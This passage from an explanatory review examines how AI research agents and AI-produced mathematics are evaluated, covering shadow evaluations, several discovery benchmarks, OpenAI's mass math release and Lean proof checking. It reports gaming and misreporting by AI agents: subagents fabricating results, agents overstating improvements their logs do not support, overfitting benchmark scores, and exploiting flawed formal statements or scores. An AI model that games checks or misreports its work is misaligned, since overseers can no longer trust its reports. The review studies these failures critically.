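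David Africa, one of the original authors, gave the paper 2 out of 6. Africa saw no principled reason for the choice of traits, and noted that the results did not hold when the agent expanded the list to ten. But Africa was interested in one finding. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

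### An alarm for silent failures

The other question came from the University of Toronto and concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. Given the records of past patients and their diagnoses, for example, such a model can predict diagnoses for new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the true diagnoses arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the patients had changed in ways that did no harm to accuracy. The alarm also had to make use of a property specific to this type of model.

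The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage over methods that work with any model. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, gave the paper 1 out of 6 and called the argument "proof by example". In Nguyen's experience, these particular signals do not work, but a few failures cannot show that every other signal would fail too.

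The agent recommended an alarm based on how confident the model was in its predictions. Nguyen considered this a copy of earlier work. It beat two published alarms on artificial data, but was much weaker on real data, where its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. (AUROC is the chance that an alarm rates a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

### Where the six days went

Both agents started well, with first hypotheses that the original authors said resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them as soon as a result was poor. Because they tried their most ambitious ideas first, each rejection left them with something less interesting. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

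The agent reviewing the drafts did not recommend acceptance once in fifteen rounds, but neither research agent ever started again from scratch. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including that the traits were hand-picked. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable automated reviewer could help train better research agents, but they cannot say whether this one was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

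The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had been encouraged to use what was left. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing graphics-card servers and gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not fix. This happened only with the OpenClaw bug. The agents' main weakness was in deciding what to test and how much evidence was enough. The researchers disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgment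 or a tendency to stick to early conclusions.

### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves. In a side comment on the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint that no blind reviewer could have made. The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

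Kirgis and colleagues disclose these problems, and bias probably does not explain the rejections, because anyone can see what is wrong with measuring cheerfulness by counting cheerful words, or with generalising from a few failed signals to all of them. But the rules may have encouraged the agents to overgeneralise, because they had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer. The original authors had also spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power than the agents did.

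Another objection is that the test measured OpenClaw as much as Claude. A reader raised it in a comment on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, discussed its results. An agent's ability to track its budget or stop exploring at the right time may depend on the software around the model. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time.

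The team therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This time a simple loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent no longer underspent, but it still planned poorly. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset in which the population had changed, but it again reported a negative result based on experiments that were too small.

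This run changed both the model and the software, so it cannot separate their effects. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) used the same model in four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and tested them on 40 open-ended problems drawn from published science. Their total scores fell between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. All four documented their evidence well but earned only about 2 of the 15 points available for running controls. The similar scores suggest that switching between general-purpose programs makes little difference, though a program designed for research might still help.

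A better model might help more. In trial runs with Claude's extended reasoning off, the papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the original authors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two rejections are evidence about the agents of mid-2026 and may soon be out of date.

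### Separating prediction from insight

Shadow evaluations take days of experts' time, so other groups have tried to score discovery automatically. For *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists to write 26 problems in six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. An agent receives puzzling observations and a way to run experiments, usually a simulator. It has four hours to find a mechanism that explains the observations, and it submits a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

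One problem concerns the flow of Antarctic ice shelves. A formula with enough adjustable numbers could predict the flow accurately without explaining why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Geng and colleagues therefore score predictive accuracy and insight separately. They measure accuracy by how well the program does on held-out data. To measure insight, the experts wrote 306 yes-or-no questions across all the problems about whether the mechanism explains particular points, and the score is the share answered yes. Two language models judge each mechanism independently and can run further experiments before they decide. They also check whether the mechanism violates basic assumptions of the field.

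| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted equally well but were 13 points apart on insight, so a good prediction score is a poor guide to how much a mechanism explains. Experts who read the logs saw one way this can happen in a neuroscience problem on foraging, where an agent adjusted the strength of simulated nerve connections until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted numbers as the mechanism.

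The size of the gap between agents and people is less certain. The experts took many of their questions from published human findings, which favours the human solutions, and an agent gets no credit for an insight that nobody thought to ask about. But the judging probably favours the agents. When the judges could not run their own experiments, Fable 5.1's insight score dropped from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of its credit depended on the judges' work. A fusion researcher who reviewed several submissions on one problem liked Fable 5.1's best, but thought it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

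### Methods that work in more than one place

An agent can also raise a score with a trick that works on only one dataset. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 140 machine learning tasks. Each task lets the agent change one component, such as the formula a network minimises during training, and limits model size so that the agent cannot raise its score just by making the model bigger. The agent's method then runs in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, simulated environments or model sizes. The final score is a geometric mean, as in Anthropic's follow-up study, so a poor result in any setting lowers it.

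In each measurement, the worst of several published human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method on each task averages 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models tested on the full benchmark, at 36.0. It beat the human average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. The agents could see the code for the human methods, but they could test their own ideas only three times before submitting. Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

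On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues also let the agents divide a computing budget among smaller and larger trial runs as they liked, instead of running full-sized tests. Performance generally fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved. This resembles the trouble with budgets in the shadow evaluations, although here the agents had a clear score to guide them.

### Novelty beside performance

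MLS-Bench does not measure how original a method is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score originality and performance separately. Let $V(s)$ be the performance of a valid solution $s$, and let $S_{\text{known}}$ be a collection of known solutions, the best of which performs at $V^*_{\text{known}}$. The performance gain is

$$G(s) = V(s) - V^*_{\text{known}}$$

and the novelty is the distance to the most similar known solution:

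$$N(s) = \min_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} D(s,h)$$

A language model compares two methods on six aspects and rates each difference from 0 to 4. The distance $D$ is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Suppose a new method differs from one known solution by 12 of the 24 possible points and from another by 6. The distances are 50 and 25, and the method's novelty is the smaller of the two, 25. An invalid solution scores zero for novelty, much like a robot that fails the minimal criterion in novelty search.

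Zhang and colleagues tested three agent designs on ten tasks, mostly from past competitions, and none beat the best human solution on any of them. Highly novel solutions often gave useless results. On a task of classifying cell images, one agent scored 83 for novelty but about 0.1 for performance, compared with 99.8 for the best known solution.

The distance measure passed a basic check. Renaming a program's variables produced an average distance of 1, and switching to a different algorithm produced nearly 10. But each of the ten tasks had only two to five known solutions for comparison, so a standard textbook method could score as highly novel if none of those solutions used it. Gupta and Pruthi's experts avoided this problem by searching the literature.

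### Could agents overfit these scores too?

These tests are also benchmarks, and some of their results show how agents could overfit them. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, insight's contribution to its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. Knowing the questions may have led the agent to run better experiments, but a scientist facing a real puzzle doesn't have such a list. A developer who trained an agent on the 306 questions could raise its score without making it better at finding its own questions.

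Lyu and colleagues saw overfitting directly when they let two optimisation methods search for longer. One evolved a population of programs, and the other kept training the model on its experimental results. Both could see two of a task's three settings. Scores on those two held steady or improved, while scores on the hidden setting fell. For most ordinary agents, which made only a few revisions, the gap between familiar settings and an unfamiliar one shrank as they worked. The overfitting therefore seems to come from prolonged optimisation against too few settings.

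Asking an agent for novelty can also lower its performance. When Zhang and colleagues told one agent to be innovative on three tasks, its novelty score rose on two of them, but its performance fell on all three.

A possible defence is to grade the research process, as *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses a language model to pick out each claim in an agent's log and link it to the experiments that tested it. A claim earns credit only if the agent ran a relevant experiment, so thoughtful-sounding notes alone earn none. The method needs no answer key. In 119 runs on tasks such as improving language models and designing chips, the logged results supported only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed.

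An agent trained to raise this score could perhaps do so by making many easy predictions and testing each one. Shi and colleagues built in defences against several such tactics, but they scored existing runs, so they did not test the defences against an agent trained to get around them. The score also depends on what the log contains. On the measure of experimental skill, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 while the other models averaged between 0.29 and 0.51, apparently because its reasoning was missing from its logs.

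Overfitting to such scores will become more likely if developers train agents with them. *TruthInsightBench* presents its automated score as a feedback signal for agents that improve themselves, which would turn a measure of good scientific practice into a target to optimize. Shadow evaluations are harder to overfit because each one uses a fresh question. But contamination becomes possible once the original paper is public, as the personality paper already is.

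### Are checkable tasks enough?

Agents that do badly on open questions might still speed up AI research enormously, if most of that research consists of tasks with a clear score. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. (Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page report on the model does not mention this.)

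The AI Futures Project gives more weight to this possibility in its forecasts. Its original model predicted when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group based this prediction on measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can handle, and so treated progress on fairly checkable work as a route to faster research. In a later update, the group said that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

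Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in making AI systems cheaper and faster to run. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in general, because the slowest part of the work would hold back the rest. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

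$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does the checkable part of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast when that part is half of the work, but about nine times as fast when it is 90%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on $p$, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

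The share can also change, because companies can divide the work differently. In both shadow evaluations, the original authors thought the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable, and the agent handled the engineering without trouble. A researcher who stepped in after five hours and insisted on better data might have produced a useful paper with much less effort than usual. Tests of agents working alone cannot measure that benefit.

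## Open mathematical problems as a test of AI

Kirgis and colleagues had to ask each paper's authors to grade the agents' answers because no program could assess their quality. In mathematics, software can check a proof. The field also has thousands of unsolved problems, which resist contamination because models have no published answers to memorise. If a model proves an open conjecture, it must have worked out at least part of the argument, an inference that a passing score on SWE-bench Verified does not support.

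Each problem works as a test only until someone publishes a solution, though, because later models can learn it in training. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an open problem may be far beyond any current solver. A contest called First Proof avoided this difficulty in February 2026 by using ten research problems whose solutions its organisers had found but not yet published. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

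### When somebody already has the answer

A problem may be listed as "open" only because the person who keeps the list does not know of a solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of those years earlier. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted the post. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it tests a model's ability to search the literature rather than its ability to solve open problems.

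It is harder to rule out that an AI system drew on unpublished answers. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

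The proof is correct and was new to the literature, whoever had the idea. The dispute affects who gets credit and how strong the result is as evidence of the model's ability, since even a rumour that a certain method works can save a solver months of trying others.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given the model. The table estimates how the attempts turned out, using percentages from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

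| Outcome | Problems | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 1% |
| No result published | about 3,630 | 91% |

Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about 11 times higher.

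Readers can make that correction only because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. When the company released ten results in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Hiding failures does less damage here than on Chatbot Arena, because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed, but it would still make the model look more reliable than it is. The 9% success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%.

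Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the first three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Within four days OpenAI had repaired 14 more papers. By then 17 of the 722 papers, or about 2%, were known to be faulty, but few people had had time to read them.

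Errors can spread because the papers build on one another. One of them settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, proving that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other papers from the same release.

Checking proofs by eye also gets less reliable as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model solves 300 problems out of 4,000, and on 2% of the remaining 3,700 it writes a wrong proof that its first readers accept. Its published results would then include 74 false ones, about a fifth of the total. That share would be higher for a model that solved fewer problems with the same error rate.

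### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. At release, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, the most widely used proof assistant in this work, and the company promised to add more. According to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers had Lean code in November.

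Take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem more_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p
```

For every natural number $n$ there is a prime $p$ larger than $n$. To prove it, multiply the numbers from 1 to $n$, add 1, and let $p$ be the smallest prime factor of the result. For $n = 5$ this gives $120 + 1 = 121 = 11 \times 11$, so $p$ is 11. Dividing the result by any prime up to $n$ leaves a remainder of 1, so $p$ must be larger than $n$.

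Now suppose the author writes "subtract 1" by mistake. The argument still works for every $n \geq 3$, but for $n = 2$ it gives $2 - 1 = 1$, which has no prime factors. A tired reader could miss this, but Lean would reject the proof until the author dealt with that case.

Lean does not check whether the statement is the one the author meant. Here is a version with one symbol changed:

```lean
theorem slip (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p → n < p
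```

This requires only a number $p$ such that, if $p$ is prime, then $p$ is larger than $n$. The number 4 works for every $n$ because it isn't prime, and in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. Lean would accept that one-line proof, even though it has nothing to do with how many primes there are. If the formal version of a famous conjecture contained the same mistake, a model could "solve" it immediately, much as AlphaEvolve exploited a flawed score for networks of triangles.

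People also have to judge whether a theorem is new and worth knowing. Lean would accept a proof of the first statement above, even though Euclid proved it some 2,300 years ago. It would also accept a proof that 1,000,003 is prime, which is of little interest. Gupta and Pruthi's search for the originals of AI-written proposals showed that even specialists can find novelty hard to judge.

Checking a statement still takes much less reading than checking a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that, for OpenAI's ten August results, a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms each proof uses, which matters because someone can prove anything in Lean by adding an axiom that assumes it.

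The most celebrated result of the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. It establishes that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) \le \tfrac{7}{8}$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of the complex number $s$. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every "nontrivial" zero at exactly ½. With the limit of 7/8, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{24}$, that is an error of about $10^{21}$, while the Riemann hypothesis would bring it down to about $10^{12}$.

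The paper is 199 pages, but the formal statement takes only nine lines. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for the kind of error shown above. Other statements may need more care. Erdős, for instance, sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible reading. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

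### Counting solved problems

A company that announces its own successes can choose which problems to count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead uses an outside list of open problems, ranked by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved between about June and November 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

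Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, which is a rough guide to its importance, but a jump from four a year to 32 in six months is too large for the choice of ranking to explain. There is also strong evidence that the models do not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 21%.

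Open problems are now running out as a test, much as earlier benchmarks did. On November 20, about six weeks after OpenAI published the 7/8 limit, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with internal Claude models. Easier problems remain plentiful. Left to Solve, a website with a public leaderboard, lists 57,410 of them and invites anyone to try one with an AI agent. A proof checker verifies the answers, but only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, have a formal statement so far. The site also publishes failed attempts, which few benchmark leaderboards do.

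### The medallists' objection

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to treating their subject as a test of AI. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted it on September 11. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

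The medallists' argument resembles Goodhart's law. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because people could rarely solve one without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until it could go into a textbook. An AI company that wants the solution as a demonstration of ability has little reason to do any of this. The medallists say that companies often announce results in a rush, without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work they used. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on suitable problems.

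OpenAI's zeta function paper shows that a problem can be solved with few new ideas. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who found "nothing much" original in it, but add that it proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and makes two existing methods work together. Four other papers in the release already cite it. Mathematicians have found new ideas elsewhere in the release too. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another field, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A solved problem has therefore become a less reliable proxy for insight, but it can still bring insight if somebody extracts it.

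Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that mathematics gets its value from understanding, but thinks the objections will hold up poorly over time because standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen does not regard it as a defect that an AI's proof may take many people to interpret. The comparison holds for the length of the proofs but is weaker for their origin, because people wrote the classification over decades and at least one person had understood each part.

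The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position between the two. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he mocks a separate group's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", and expects the new ideas to prove useful once people understand them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, and wants the profession to press AI companies to behave better.

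### OpenAI's answer

In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had already reported accusations that OpenAI was ignoring academic norms. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company also promised small updates to the disputed paper.

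OpenAI took advice on its October 6 release from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

OpenAI gave its fullest answer on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand three new results and advise on how to release each one. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and formalised it in Lean the next day, so its soundness was nearly settled when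 the shepherds began work.

Calling a proof "raw data" concedes much of the medallists' argument, since it means that a correct proof is only the start of understanding. The shepherds also address the complaint about haste, but the company still chooses the problems and sets the pace, and mathematicians do most of the slow work. If one specialist needed a week to understand each of the 722 October manuscripts, the job would take about 14 years. Thousands of mathematicians could share it, but they would have less time for their own research.

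Access to the model would help outside researchers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports objections that outsiders cannot use the model, which OpenAI says it is working to release. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Checking a proof in Lean requires neither, but a record of failed approaches could help a reader see why the successful one works.

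### Biology has no proof checker

According to Fortune (2026), an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, and others had verified the result by the next morning. A claim about living cells usually takes far longer to test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents proposed mechanisms that scientists still have to test by experiment.

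A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is harder to assess. The company said about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anyone can look up the DNA sequences to confirm that they exist. But the resemblance only suggests what the enzymes might do, and their function was still unknown in early October. Determining it requires laboratory work, such as making the proteins and testing whether they cut DNA.

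The discovery's novelty was also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

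According to The New York Times, Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen data could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. Two groups searching the same public databases could also find the same enzymes independently.

Even if Mestre is right about the overlap, the system was new to the literature because the Copenhagen team had not published it, though the team's earlier work gives it a claim to credit. Mestre also suspects that people guided the agents, which bears on how much the agents did on their own. Complete logs of the prompts and searches, like those Beel and colleagues propose for AI-written papers, would show what people told the agents to look for, but not what the enzymes do.
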